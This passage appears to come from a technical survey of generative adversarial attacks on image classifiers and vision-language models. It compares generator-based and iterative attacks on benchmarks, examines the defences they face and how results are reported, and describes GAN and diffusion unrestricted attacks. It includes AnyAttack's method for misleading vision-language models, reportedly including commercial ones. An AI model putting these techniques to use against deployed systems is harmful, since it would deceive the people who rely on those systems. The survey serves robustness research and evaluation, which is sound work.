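| CGNC, fine-tuned for each label | 8 | 70.0% | 68.8% |
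| Dual-Flow | 1 | 74.0% | 70.8% |

TTP's lead over CDA disappears with Inception-v3. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026) likewise finds that TTP works best on victim models built like its surrogate.

Using one network for eight labels lowers CGNC's success rate by 17 points with Inception-v3 as the surrogate. Dual-Flow's rate drops by only about 3 points from the 76.8% of its single-label version. The smaller drop supports Chen and colleagues' view that ordinary generators are too small for the task. Dual-Flow succeeds less often than CGNC on the surrogate itself (90.1% against 96.0% with Inception-v3), so its advantage is specific to transfer.

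CGNC's gain over C-GSP is smaller than Fang and colleagues report. They give average gains of 10.1 and 17.9 points, but their C-GSP scores for two of the victim models are far below those Yang and colleagues published. With the published scores, the gains are 1.7 and 11.4 points. Their headline gain of 21.5 points on DenseNet-121 also appears to use C-GSP's score on a different network, DenseNet-201, where the gain is 18.5 points.

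The description may not explain much of that gain either. In an ablation without cross-attention, replacing bare labels with CLIP's encodings raised average success on four unfamiliar classifiers from 57.4% to 59.2%. Adding cross-attention raised it to 65.4%. Fang and colleagues didn't test cross-attention with bare labels, so the improvement could come from cross-attention itself rather than from the meaning of the text.

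### Using a picture as the target

*AIM* (Li, Ma and Jiang, 2025) gives the generator a guiding image of the target class. At several layers, a small module resizes the guiding image and computes two numbers, α and β, for each value f in the generator's feature map. It then replaces f with (1 + α) · f + β, so the guiding image can strengthen or weaken features at particular places.

Training pulls the surrogate's output scores and middle-layer features for the altered image towards those for the guiding image, and pushes them away from those for the original. With ResNet-152 as the surrogate, the average success rate was 16.5% with the loss on scores alone, 42.1% with the loss on features, and 61.5% with both.

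TTP averaged 42.6% on the same test, which used three target classes and a budget of 16. Both averages cover ten classifiers, including the surrogate. The difference was largest on the three transformers, where AIM reached 21.0% and TTP 5.8%. The module raised the time per image from 3.0 to 7.8 milliseconds.

A better guiding image can raise the success rate. For one target, the great grey owl, a hand-picked image raised it from 57.2% to as much as 65.1%, but choosing images by their CLIP score lowered it to about 51%.

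In principle, an attacker could switch to any class by changing the guiding image. Li and colleagues trained generators for only three classes, so their experiments don't show whether one network could handle hundreds of target classes, or a target class it hadn't seen in training.

Pictures and descriptions of the target might help because successful targeted perturbations seem to contain a faint picture of the target that many models recognise, much like the universal patterns described earlier. Yang and colleagues scaled C-GSP's perturbations to the full range of pixel values and fed them to classifiers without any photograph. Three classifiers that had not been used to make the perturbations gave the target label an average confidence of 0.35 to 0.46, compared with less than 0.01 for perturbations from an iterative attack with momentum.

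### Vision-language models

An attacker may want a vision-language model, which takes both images and text, to describe a landscape as a car crash, for example. No fixed list of labels covers such targets. *AnyAttack* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2024) can use any picture as the target and trains the generator without labels.

In AnyAttack, a frozen CLIP encoder turns the target picture into 512 numbers, and the generator turns those into a perturbation. Training adds the perturbation to an unrelated photograph and passes the sum through the same encoder. The loss falls as the resulting encoding gets closer to that of the target picture and farther from those of the other pictures in the batch. AnyAttack adds each perturbation to several photographs in each round so that it doesn't depend on any one of them. The generator doesn't take the photograph as input, so it produces a universal perturbation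 for each target picture.

Zhang, Ye and colleagues trained the generator on LAION-400M, about 400 million images from the web. They then fine-tuned it for particular tasks, using CLIP either alone or with auxiliary surrogates. In a retrieval test, the victim model ranked captions for the altered image, and the attack succeeded if the target picture's caption came first. In SNLI-VE, the victim judged whether the image supported a statement, and the attack succeeded if the answer fitted the target picture.

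| Test | Best iterative attack | AnyAttack, CLIP surrogate only | AnyAttack with auxiliary surrogates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caption retrieval, CLIP ViT-B/16 | 6.8% | 12.2% | 14.8% |
| Caption retrieval, CLIP ViT-L/14 | 5.4% | 4.8% | 12.0% |
| SNLI-VE | 24.8% | 17.5% | 44.8% |

When it used only the CLIP surrogate, AnyAttack lost to an iterative attack on two of the three tests, despite its huge training set. Most of its lead comes from the auxiliary surrogates. A fairer test would run the iterative attacks on the same group of surrogates, especially since using several surrogates helped the logit attack so much on ImageNet. Even though both retrieval victims are CLIP models, like the main surrogate, the best version ranked the target's caption first in only about one case in seven.

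Zhang, Ye and colleagues report that the attack also transferred to commercial systems from Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. Those companies have since replaced their 2024 models, so the result doesn't show how well the attack would work on current ones. *SGHA-Attack* (2026) also aims for targeted attacks that transfer between vision-language models.

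## How do generators compare with iterative attacks under the same test?

Nakka and Salzmann's generator fooled unfamiliar models about twice as often as PGD did, but PGD is one of the weakest attacks for transfer. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, a benchmark from February 2026, tests generators under the same conditions as iterative attacks much stronger than PGD. Each attack can change every pixel of 1,000 photographs by up to 16, and the usual surrogate is a ResNet-50. The victims are that ResNet-50, three other convolutional networks, four transformers and five defences. Iterative attacks run for 10 steps when any wrong label counts as success, and for 300 when they must produce a chosen label.

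### Any wrong label

The benchmark scores an untargeted attack by the share of altered photographs that the victim mislabels. Its published averages cover all 13 victims, including the surrogate. The other columns below exclude the surrogate and average the scores by type of victim.

| Attack | Trained generator? | Published average | Other convolutional networks | Transformers | Defences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
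| I-FGSM | No | 27.7% | 29.3% | 12.3% | 24.6% |
| MI-FGSM | No | 38.3% | 49.6% | 22.8% | 31.5% |
| DiffAttack | No | 48.2% | 49.9% | 41.7% | 43.6% |
| GE-AdvGAN | Yes | 52.2% | 86.7% | 23.8% | 51.2% |
| dSVA | Yes | 58.5% | 90.0% | 53.0% | 42.1% |
| CDA | Yes | 69.6% | 97.8% | 60.8% | 54.3% |
| LTP | Yes | 75.1% | 99.0% | 78.9% | 52.7% |
| L2T | No | 76.4% | 93.3% | 79.6% | 59.2% |
| MEF | No | 77.5% | 93.6% | 81.6% | 60.3% |
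| DRA | No | 86.4% | 96.5% | 82.0% | 82.3% |
| OPS | No | 91.2% | 98.7% | 94.8% | 82.0% |

I-FGSM is PGD without the random start, and MI-FGSM adds momentum to it. L2T learns which image transformations to apply before computing each gradient. MEF searches for a region where neighbouring images also have high loss. DRA fine-tunes the surrogate before attacking it. OPS combines gradients from many transformed and randomly perturbed copies of the image.

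LTP does better than its published average suggests, because it falls behind mainly on the defences. On the seven unfamiliar models without defences, it averages 87.5%, slightly ahead of MEF at 86.7%. Among attacks built on a ResNet-50 alone, only DRA (88.2%) and OPS (96.5%) score higher. The other generators lose much more than LTP does on transformers. GE-AdvGAN, for example, fools VGG-16 90.1% of the time but the transformer PiT only 12.1% of the time.

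Including the surrogate raises the averages of weak attacks the most. I-FGSM fools the surrogate, a ResNet-50, 99.6% of the time, which contributes 7.7 of the 27.7 points in its average.

The benchmark classifies DiffAttack as a "generation-based" attack, but DiffAttack uses a pretrained diffusion model to optimise a separate internal code for each photograph. Its score of 48.2% is therefore weak evidence of how one-pass generators perform.

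The benchmark paper also warns against comparing attacks across categories, because the techniques can be combined. For instance, an iterative attack can use LTP's feature loss, and GE-AdvGAN already trains its generator on averaged gradients. The warning is reasonable, but an attacker still has to choose between training a generator and attacking each image separately. The scores can help with that choice if they are read as results for particular implementations. They probably understate what iterative attacks can do, since the benchmark leaves out combinations of techniques from different categories. *Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly* (2023) looked for the best such combinations.

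### What the defences stop

One of the five defences is adversarial training (AT). The other four work in different ways:

- HGD puts a denoising network in front of the classifier, trained so that the classifier's deep features match those for the original photograph.
- Randomised smoothing (RS) classifies many noisy copies of the image and takes the most common label.
- NRP uses a network trained to remove perturbations that disturb a model's features.
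- DiffPure adds noise to the image and has a diffusion model remove it, ideally along with the perturbation.

| Attack | AT | HGD | RS | NRP | DiffPure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | 39.7% | 5.9% | 26.2% | 42.3% | 8.7% |
| MEF | 47.6% | 86.7% | 41.2% | 81.6% | 44.3% |
| CDA | 42.1% | 94.8% | 31.3% | 70.8% | 32.5% |
| LTP | 41.1% | 97.3% | 29.4% | 69.8% | 26.0% |
| DRA | 70.8% | 93.2% | 85.7% | 86.4% | 75.3% |
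| OPS | 60.9% | 98.1% | 69.4% | 92.5% | 88.9% |

Nearly every attack scores about 40% against the adversarially trained classifier, and most of that is the classifier's ordinary error. The benchmark took this defence from *Fast is better than free* (Wong, Rice and Kolter, 2020), which used FGSM examples with a random start for training because they take less computation to generate than PGD examples. Adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on ordinary photographs. A comparable ResNet-50 in *Adversarial Training for Free!* (2019) correctly classifies 60.2% of unaltered photographs, so it mislabels about 40% even without an attack.

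The benchmark has no row for unaltered photographs, but the scores of its weakest attacks suggest a similar error rate. I-FGSM scores 39.7%, and a weak generator called ADA scores 38.4%. If the classifier's error without an attack is 39% or 40%, LTP and CDA added only one to three points, while OPS added about 20 and DRA about 30.

An attack with full access to a classifier trained this way can still fool it with changes much smaller than 16 levels. In experiments by Wong and colleagues, PGD with a budget of only 2 levels reduced such an ImageNet classifier's accuracy to 43%. The generators' perturbations are eight times larger but exploit weaknesses that the hardened classifier mostly lacks.

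Smoothing probably has a similar error floor. I-FGSM scores 26.2% against it, and several other weak attacks score between 26% and 28%, so LTP's 29.4% may be only about three points above the ordinary error rate. HGD stops I-FGSM but gives almost no protection against LTP or CDA.

DiffPure is the only purifier that defends fairly well against both generators. DiffAttack scores 34.3% against DiffPure, higher than either generator, although it is much weaker on undefended models. This fits the claim in the DiffAttack paper, *Diffusion Models for Imperceptible and Transferable Adversarial Attack* (2023), that purification weakens DiffAttack less than it weakens other attacks.

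### A chosen label

Targeted scores don't have this problem, because a classifier's ordinary mistakes rarely land on the one label in 1,000 that the attacker wanted.

| Attack | Trained generator? | Published average | Seven unfamiliar undefended models | AT | RS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2T | No | 56.6% | 77.6% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| M3D | Yes | 46.8% | 61.9% | 0.2% | 0.4% |
| Everywhere | No | 41.3% | 54.0% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
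| CFM | No | 37.7% | 47.6% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| TTP | Yes | 29.9% | 36.6% | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| AIM | Yes | 23.2% | 28.7% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Logit loss | No | 14.8% | 14.6% | 0.1% | 0.0% |

In this table, M3D beats every iterative attack designed for chosen labels, including Everywhere, which attacks many small regions of the image at once, and CFM, which mixes in features from other photographs. L2T has the best overall result, although it is a general-purpose method. The generators' success rates depend heavily on the model being attacked. M3D succeeds 89.2% of the time on VGG-16 and 32.5% on ViT, while L2T succeeds 80.5% and 41.5% of the time.

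No generator succeeds more than 0.4% of the time against adversarial training and smoothing. NRP and DiffPure limit all three generators to 3.5% or less. HGD again offers little protection, and M3D produces the chosen label 80.2% of the time against it.

Every other attack does far better on undefended VGG-16 than on the hardened models, but OPS reaches only 19.7% on VGG-16, compared with 45.2% on the adversarially trained classifier and 36.3% on the smoothed one. The columns for the hardened models may count any wrong label as a success, not just the target label. They need checking before anyone concludes that OPS can force a chosen label on hardened classifiers.

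The logit attack also does much worse in this benchmark than in the test by Zhao, Liu and Larson, where it reached 72.5% on VGG-16 with the same budget and a ResNet-50 surrogate. It reaches 22.8% in the benchmark, and succeeds only 57.2% of the time even on the surrogate. The surrogate's weights may differ between the two tests, and the benchmark mostly tests each technique without the others that researchers usually combine with it. Whatever the cause, the low benchmark score is weak evidence that generators have overtaken the logit attack.

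### More steps and a smaller budget

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Transferable Adversarial Images*, tested 23 attacks, five of them generators, against a PGD baseline. They also used a ResNet-50 surrogate, but gave most iterative attacks 50 steps. Their 5,000 photographs were ones that all four of their convolutional networks classified correctly, so ordinary errors barely affect the undefended scores. Here are the average rates of wrong labels on DenseNet-121, VGG-19, Inception-v3 and a ViT:

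| Attack | Trained generator? | Budget of 16 | Budget of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDA | Yes | 94.6% | 41.3% |
| LTP | Yes | 92.7% | 65.6% |
| RFA, slightly hardened surrogate | No | 87.0% | 73.6% |
| TTP, any wrong label | Yes | 86.9% | 49.3% |
| FIA | No | 86.2% | 63.1% |
| BIA | Yes | 83.4% | 53.7% |
| DIM | No | 76.2% | 62.8% |
| GAP | Yes | 67.4% | 34.2% |
| PGD | No | 54.3% | 36.3% |

FIA disturbs the surrogate features that matter most for its prediction. RFA runs an iterative attack on an adversarially trained surrogate.

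With a budget of 16, CDA and LTP have the highest success rates. When the budget is halved, CDA's success rate falls by more than half, to only five points above PGD's, while DIM's falls by 13 points. LTP still does well at 8, but RFA beats it. A pattern that works on any photograph by overpowering its content presumably needs a large budget, and TTP also lost its advantage over the logit attack when the budget was reduced. Tests at 16 therefore favour generators. Many generator papers, including the one by Jeong and colleagues, use 10.

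The training budget also affects transfer. Zhao and colleagues trained GAP's generator with budgets from 4 to 32. When they attacked with a budget of 16, transfer varied by about 25 points depending on the training budget. Training with a budget between 8 and 16 worked best for every attack budget, although one would expect matching the two budgets to work best. They have no explanation for this. The usual training budget of 10 falls within that range, so it is a sensible default, at least for GAP.

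### Where the two tests disagree about defences

Zhao and colleagues report that their adversarially trained classifier gets 77.8% of unaltered photographs right, an error rate of 22.2%. PGD's success rate against it is 22.1%, so the attack adds no errors. Of the five generators, CDA does best at 26.0%, while LTP reaches 23.4%.

An iterative attack can do much better than the generators. RFA with a more strongly hardened surrogate reaches 62.0%, though it does worse than PGD on ordinary VGG-19. The generators were trained against ordinary surrogates, so their failure may be due more to the surrogates than to the generators themselves. Training LTP's generator against RFA's surrogate would help test this.

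The results for NRP conflict sharply:

| Attack | NRP, Zhao and colleagues | NRP, 2026 benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| PGD or I-FGSM | 78.9% | 42.3% |
| CDA | 3.9% | 70.8% |
| LTP | 14.3% | 69.8% |

In the earlier test, NRP stopped nearly all of CDA's attacks and few of PGD's. The benchmark found the opposite. Zhao and colleagues argue that NRP learned from smooth perturbations like the generators' and so removes those best, while DiffPure works with fine-grained noise and misses smooth patterns. The argument fits CDA, which gets past their DiffPure 62.0% of the time. It fits the other generators less well, since GAP (16.8%), BIA (20.0%) and LTP (28.9%) do about as well against DiffPure as many iterative attacks.

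The results might conflict because the set-ups differed. NRP exists in more than one version, and its results also depend on the classifier behind the purifier. *NCIS* (2021) tested two versions and found both weaker than the original paper reported, perhaps because their training didn't generalise to other kinds of attack. Until someone runs the same copy of NRP in both set-ups, neither result shows whether NRP stops generators.

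Zhao and colleagues also tested PubDef, a classifier trained on attacks from 24 public models. It mislabeled LTP's images 99.3% of the time, but its designers had aimed for a budget of 4. On Google Cloud Vision, LTP changed the top label for 94 of 100 photographs, compared with 79 for the best iterative attack and 55 for PGD. Many of the service's labels overlap, so a changed label is not always a mistake.

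### Visible and easy to trace

Perturbations under the same per-pixel limit can differ greatly in total change. In Zhao and colleagues' measurements with a limit of 16, CDA's perturbations had roughly two and a half times the average squared size of PGD's. LPIPS, a learned measure of how different two images look, was 0.175 for PGD and between 0.250 and 0.400 for the five generators.

Iterative attacks can be visible too. MI-FGSM scored 0.290 on the same measure, worse than LTP at 0.250, and it transferred far less often. Most generators do stand out on FID, which compares whole collections of images. PGD scored 34, while four of the generators scored between 146 and 230. (CDA's published value of 1,099 looks like a misprint.) Generators may score so much worse because adding similar patterns to every photograph shifts the whole collection in one direction.

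Ten graduate students who knew about adversarial examples compared 3,000 pairs of altered photographs and rated the generators' images lowest in quality. The pairs came from only ten original photographs, so the ranking could partly reflect which photographs were chosen.

Shared patterns also help a defender work out which attack made an image. Zhao and colleagues trained a small network to identify which of the 24 attacks had altered a photograph, using only the altered photograph. It was right 60.4% of the time, compared with about 4% for guessing, and it identified the generators perfectly. The victim model's predictions can also be a clue, because it classified almost every photograph altered by CDA as "harp".

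A defender would find this harder in practice, because the network learned from 400 images made by each of the generators it later had to recognise. An attacker who trained a new generator, with a different surrogate or loss, would probably produce a different pattern, and the study doesn't test whether the network would still recognise it.

### What makes a comparison misleading

The easiest mistake to fix is leaving the row for unaltered images out of the results table. *NatADiff* (2025) includes one. Its published average for PGD is 17.6% over nine victim models, one of which is the surrogate used to craft the attack. Without the surrogate, the average is 7.3%. The other eight models mislabel 5.7% of unaltered images, so PGD added 1.6 points.

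Papers also mix up success rates and fooling rates. Suppose a classifier labels 60% of photographs correctly and an attack changes nothing. The fooling rate is zero, but the benchmark would report a 40% success rate. Nakka and Salzmann report an average fooling rate of 86.8% for LTP, which is close to its 87.5% success rate in the benchmark, but the two numbers measure different things, and the tests used different budgets and victims.

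The surrogate's weights can matter as much as its design. The benchmark reports that torchvision, a library that supplies trained classifiers, has updated its ResNets with more robust weights, and it recommends using them. Two papers that both report using "ResNet-50" can therefore be using networks that are not equally easy to attack.

Some researchers test adversarial images with fractional pixel values, which ordinary image files can't store. For example, a generator might set a pixel to 131.4, but the file stores 131. This rounding changes little at a perturbation budget of 16 but matters more at small budgets. JPEG compression can remove much more of the perturbation than rounding does. The benchmark recommends saving every image as a file before testing it.

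The choice of victims can also change the ranking. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Transferability* (2023) retested 12 attacks on 18 models and found that earlier work had often overestimated transfer. *TransferBench* came to a similar conclusion about attacks that use several surrogates, because researchers had tested them without considering how the choice of surrogates affects transfer or how well the attacks work against robust victims.

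Unequal computation is harder to correct for. Many iterative attacks compute gradients for several altered copies of the image at every step, and researchers often test a new attack with more copies than the attacks they compare it with. Zhao and colleagues show the effect with VT, which averages gradients over noisy copies. On one pair of models, VT reached 68.6% with 20 copies, and DIM reached 65.4% with one. With 20 copies, DIM reached 76.5%.

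The 2026 benchmark sets the number of steps but gives no gradient totals for its strongest attacks. Ten steps with 20 copies, for example, would take 200 gradients per photograph, so ten steps of OPS can require many times as much computation as ten steps of I-FGSM. The paper recommends that future work report this computation.

Zhao and colleagues ran their attacks on transformed copies for 50 steps with five copies per step, or 250 gradients per photograph. At that rate, attacking their 5,000 photographs takes about as many gradients as training a generator for one pass through ImageNet.

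## What can a generative model do when the attack need not stay close to an original image?

Most of the attacks described so far start from a photograph and keep every pixel within a fixed distance of its original value. An unrestricted attack has no such limit. *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models* (Song, Kushman and colleagues, 2018) defines an unrestricted adversarial example as any image that people recognise as one class and the classifier labels as another. In the paper's example, a conventional attacker puts stickers on an existing stop sign, while an unrestricted attacker could manufacture a new sign with a different font or size, as long as people still read it as a stop sign.

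Removing the limit creates a new difficulty. A change of a few levels per pixel can't turn a 3 into an 8, so an altered photograph keeps its original label. A newly generated image has no original. If the attacker asks a generative model for a 3 and the classifier answers "8", the classifier may be wrong, or the model may have drawn an 8. Someone has to look at the image to find out. The success rate is therefore a product:

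success = share of images the victim labels differently from the intended class × share of those that people still assign to the intended class

Many papers report only the first factor.

### Searching near an existing image

The random numbers that a GAN's generator G takes as input form a latent code. Nearby codes usually give similar images, so a small change to the code might thicken a pen stroke where a small change to the pixels would add noise. Zhao, Dua and Singh (2017), in *Generating Natural Adversarial Examples*, look for attacks among these codes. They train a GAN and a second network, the inverter I, which estimates the code behind a given image. To attack an image x, they look for the nearest code whose image gets a different label from the victim f:

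minimise ‖z − I(x)‖ subject to f(G(z)) ≠ f(x)

The search draws 5,000 random codes close to I(x), runs the victim model on each resulting image, and widens the range until a label changes. A coarse-to-fine version is about four times faster. Both need only the labels the victim model outputs.

On MNIST, the code had to move an average of 1.24 to fool a random forest with 90.45% accuracy, and 1.61 to fool a neural network with 98.71% accuracy. Larger moves gave less convincing digits. In a pilot study with 20 digits and 13 responses per question, people said that 88% of the attacks on the random forest looked handwritten, compared with 71% of those on the network. Fooling a more accurate classifier therefore takes a larger move, which is more likely to change the image's true class.

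Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that large changes can alter an image's class. This is hard to judge in their photographs of churches and towers. To change the prediction from "church" to "tower", the search sharpened roofs, narrowed buildings and turned a tree into a tower. A classifier that labels such an image "tower" may well be right. In the pilot study, people judged whether digits looked handwritten and which of two was closer to the original, but they were not asked which digit they saw.

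The same search works on sentences, because the latent code is continuous even though words are discrete. In one example, a classifier labeled whether a sentence contradicts the statement that a man is grilling. The search changed "The man is walking his dog" to "The person is walking a dog", and the classifier no longer labeled it a contradiction. Fooling the best of three such classifiers required larger edits, and people rated only 58% of the new sentences as similar to the originals.

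Later work changed the search method. *Metrics and methods for robustness evaluation of neural networks with generative models* (2020) follows gradients through the latent space and reports visibly smaller changes. *Adversarial attacks to image classification systems using evolutionary algorithms* (2025) improves a population of codes by evolutionary search.

### Creating images from scratch

Song and colleagues don't start from an existing image. Their GAN takes a class y as well as a code z, and they train it with an auxiliary classifier c that learns to recognise the classes. To make an image of class y that the victim labels t, they draw a random code z⁰ and take gradient steps on z to minimise

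−log f(t | g(z, y)) + λ₁ · average over i of max(|zᵢ − zᵢ⁰| − ε, 0) − λ₂ · log c(y | g(z, y))

Here g(z, y) is the generated image, and f(t | ·) and c(y | ·) are the probabilities that the victim and the auxiliary classifier assign to labels t and y. The first term pushes the victim towards predicting t. The second keeps the code near its random start, so that different starts give different images. Its ε applies to the code, not the pixels. If ε is 0.1 and one number in the code has moved by 0.3, that number adds 0.2 to the term before averaging. The third term is meant to keep the image in class y, but Song and colleagues set λ₂ to zero for every MNIST experiment. In those experiments, only the GAN's training and the short distance from z⁰ helped keep the image in that class.

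Each attempt takes 100 to 500 gradient steps, and a failed attempt restarts from a new code. Every finished image fools the victim classifier by construction, so Song and colleagues measure success as the share of images that five online workers assign to the intended class by majority vote. On real MNIST digits, such votes matched the true label 99.6% of the time.

They attacked two certified classifiers, which come with a mathematical guarantee about perturbations up to a given size, and three adversarially trained ones:

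| Victim | Images | Attack limited to small perturbations | Unrestricted attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certified, weaker guarantee | Handwritten digits | at most 35.0% | 86.6% |
| Certified, stronger guarantee | Handwritten digits | at most 5.8% | 88.8% |
| Adversarially trained | Handwritten digits | 10.4% | 85.2% |
| Adversarially trained | House numbers | 59.9% | 84.2% |
| Adversarially trained | Faces, labelled male or female | 20.5% | 91.1% |

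The guarantees still hold, because they cover only images within 0.1 of a known digit on a 0-to-1 scale. The results show that robustness to small perturbations is weak evidence of robustness on other images of the same class. In the attacks on adversarially trained victims, the small perturbations only had to cause some wrong label, while the unrestricted attack had to produce a chosen one.

How often people agreed with the intended label varied by digit. In attacks on the two certified classifiers, people accepted 94% of the images meant to be a 3, but only 48% and 57% of those meant to be a 1. Without human labelling, all of these images would have counted as successes.

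Song and colleagues also give a reason to expect the victim to be wrong more often than the GAN when the two disagree. For random linear functions, they prove a bound on how much a small change to every input can move the average output, and the bound grows with the number of inputs. A generator has few inputs and a classifier has many, so the same small change should change the classifier's output more. They believe something similar holds for real networks but have no proof, and the results for the digit 1 show that it can fail.

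The images transferred poorly. Song and colleagues took images made to fool the adversarially trained digit classifier, kept only those that people had approved, and tested them on a normally trained copy. The copy labelled 95.1% of them correctly, compared with 99.5% of ordinary digits. Letting the attack also add pixel noise of up to 0.3 lowered the copy's accuracy to 78.3%, which means that much of the transfer came from a conventional perturbation.

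### Generators that need only one pass

Song and colleagues train their GAN once, without the victim, and then optimise each image separately. *AT-GAN* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2019) moves the optimisation into training. It copies a trained GAN generator and keeps training the copy with two losses: the victim's cross-entropy for the label the attacker wants, and the distance between the copy's image and the original generator's image for the same code and class, with a little random noise added. After this training, any random code should give an adversarial image in one pass.

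AT-GAN made 1,000 digits in 0.2 seconds, compared with 0.3 seconds for FGSM, 1.8 for PGD, and at least two and a half minutes for Song and colleagues' latent search. Against one digit classifier hardened with PGD, AT-GAN succeeded 91.4% of the time, compared with 84.6% for the latent search and 5.9% for PGD. Images that AT-GAN made to attack an undefended classifier fooled a different network 65.3% of the time, well below PGD's 97.5%.

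These rates assume that every image shows its intended digit. If only 80% did, the 91.4% rate would fall to 73%. Dunn, Pouget and colleagues (2019) criticised this assumption in *Adaptive Generation of Unrestricted Adversarial Inputs* and tested it for their own one-pass generator.

Their method also fine-tunes a trained GAN against the victim, but it keeps the discriminator to judge realism. This allows bigger departures from the original generator's images than AT-GAN's distance penalty does. The difficulty is that the two goals conflict. When Dunn and colleagues trained a GAN from random weights on both losses together, the two gradients came to point in nearly opposite directions. Training the GAN on realism alone first reduced the conflict, as did multiplying the losses instead of adding them:

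s(realism loss) · s(attack loss), where s(l) = 2 + l if l is positive and 1 + exp(l) otherwise

Suppose the victim's score for the intended class is 3 points above its highest other score. The attack loss is 3 and its factor is 5, so there is much to gain from fooling the victim. Once the intended class is 3 points behind, the factor is 1.05 and cannot go below 1, so making the mistake more extreme gains almost nothing. Some randomly chosen training steps use only the realism loss.

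Dunn and colleagues attacked the certified classifier with the stronger guarantee. They discarded images that didn't fool it and asked people to label the rest. Their labels matched the intended label for 80% of these images, compared with 88.8% for latent search. The same GAN without fine-tuning sometimes fooled the classifier by accident, but the labels matched for only 66% of those images. Fine-tuning therefore produced more images that fooled the classifier, and the classifier was genuinely wrong on a larger share of them.

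They estimate that one pass is 400 to 2,000 times more efficient than latent search. The estimate counts only network passes. Latent search takes 100 to 500 steps, each with a forward and a backward pass through both the generator and the classifier. The estimate excludes the computation needed for fine-tuning and for checking which images worked.

On ImageNet, Dunn and colleagues fine-tuned BigGAN, a large image generator, and after 40 training steps over 99% of its images fooled the victim. Nobody labelled these images, so this figure gives only the first factor in the product, the rate at which images fool the victim. In the harder targeted attack, about 100 steps were enough to make the victim assign the chosen label to over 10% of the images, but the Inception Score, an automatic measure of image quality, typically fell from 70 to about 12.

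### Diffusion models

Diffusion models draw more convincing photographs than GANs do, but they need many denoising steps for each image. Dai, Liang and Xiao (2023), in *AdvDiff*, insert the attack into these steps. After each one, they nudge the partly finished image towards the wrong label t:

x* = x + σ² · s · ∇ₓ log f(t | x)

Here σ² is the amount of noise the diffusion model uses at that step and s sets the strength of the nudge. Early nudges have little effect because the victim can't classify an image that is still mostly noise. So AdvDiff also uses the victim's gradient at the finished image to adjust the starting noise, then repeats the whole process, up to five times on ImageNet. It needs no training but does require the victim's gradient at every step.

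Dai and colleagues compared attacks built on a ResNet-50. The success rates count any wrong label, and a lower FID means that the collection of images is closer to real photographs:

| Attack | Time per image | ResNet-152 | Inception-v3 | ViT-B | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack, budget of 8 | 0.5 s | 32.5% | 38.6% | 9.3% | 26.5 |
| Latent search with BigGAN | 11.2 s | 30.8% | 35.3% | 30.1% | 25.4 |
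| DiffAttack | 28.2 s | 21.1% | 43.9% | 17.4% | 20.5 |
| AdvDiff, aimed at one label | 9.2 s | 20.5% | 14.9% | 17.8% | 16.2 |
| AdvDiff, any wrong label | 9.6 s | 52.0% | 42.7% | 36.0% | 22.8 |

The untargeted version of AdvDiff transfers better but makes worse images. The table has no row for unattacked generated images, so some of the measured transfer may be mistakes the classifiers would make without an attack.

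Other diffusion attacks, including DiffAttack, start from a photograph. *Content-Based Unrestricted Adversarial Attack* (Chen et al., 2023) introduces ACA, which uses the image generator Stable Diffusion. ACA maps a photograph to a latent code and moves the code in a direction that fools the surrogate, which can change what the picture contains. Chen et al. report that ACA beats earlier attacks by an average of 13.3 to 50.4 points on ordinary classifiers.

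More recent methods still work step by step. *ScoreAdv* (2025) adds the victim's gradient at each denoising step and blends in a reference image. *VENOM* (2025) starts from a text prompt and adds momentum to the guidance, because earlier attacks that started from noise often produced distorted images. *Enhancing Diffusion-based Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks via Adversary Preferences Alignment* (2025) handles attack strength and visual consistency in separate stages because they conflict.

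### The Latent Transfer Attack

The Latent Transfer Attack, from March 2026, uses only Stable Diffusion's autoencoder and skips the denoising. The encoder compresses the photograph to a code z, and the decoder D turns the code back into an image. The attack adjusts z for 150 steps to maximise

average loss of the surrogate on resized and cropped copies of D(z) − 10 · average over pixels of max(|D(z) − x| − ε, 0)

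Each step uses four copies, so one image takes 600 surrogate gradients. Every ten steps, the attack slightly blurs the change to the code, which removes fine artefacts.

*Latent Transfer Attack* compares it with other attacks built on a ResNet-50. The published transfer averages include the surrogate, so the table below averages only the other eight classifiers. A higher PSNR means a smaller average pixel change. The results in the last column come from eight people who judged whether single images were original or modified.

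| Attack | Time per image | Success on unfamiliar models | PSNR | LPIPS | FID | Judged original |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GI-FGSM | 0.5 s | 46.2% | 25.9 | 0.323 | 96 | 19.2% |
| P2FA | 22.7 s | 81.3% | 26.9 | 0.232 | 121 | 11.5% |
| BFA | 2.2 s | 82.2% | 26.9 | 0.271 | 111 | not tested |
| DiffAttack | 68.4 s | 45.9% | 23.3 | 0.124 | 49 | 57.0% |
| Latent Transfer Attack | 38.1 s | 88.7% | 22.3 | 0.235 | 97 | 19.0% |

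GI-FGSM, P2FA and BFA are iterative attacks that don't use a generative model. BFA's success rate comes within seven points of the Latent Transfer Attack's in about a seventeenth of the time. The gap is much wider on the transformer ViT-B/16, where the Latent Transfer Attack succeeds 71.3% of the time and BFA 49.5%, and against the purifier DiffPure, where the rates are 63.9% and 26.9%. The DiffPure result fits the finding that the Latent Transfer Attack makes mostly broad, smooth changes that are hard for a purifier to separate from the photograph.

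The comparison is uneven, though, because the Latent Transfer Attack exceeds its stated budget. If no pixel changed by more than 16 levels, the PSNR could not fall below 24.05. Its average PSNR of 22.3 corresponds to a typical change of about 20 levels. The penalty is too weak to prevent this, since exceeding the budget by 10 levels at every pixel adds a penalty of only 0.39, while lowering the surrogate's probability for the true label from 1% to 0.1% improves the objective by 2.3. The success rate also barely changed when the budget varied from 4 to 32. Merely encoding and decoding a photograph gives a PSNR of 26, which breaks a budget of 8. The attack's best transfer, 98% with VGG-16 as the surrogate, had a PSNR of 18.8, or a typical change of about 29 levels.

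### One pass or many?

The methods differ greatly in how much work each new image takes:

| Method | Starts from | Work for each new image |
|---|---|---|
| AT-GAN | Random code and a class | One generator pass |
| Dunn's fine-tuned GAN | Random code and a class | One generator pass, plus a check by the victim |
| Song's latent search | Random code and a class | 100 to 500 gradient steps per attempt |
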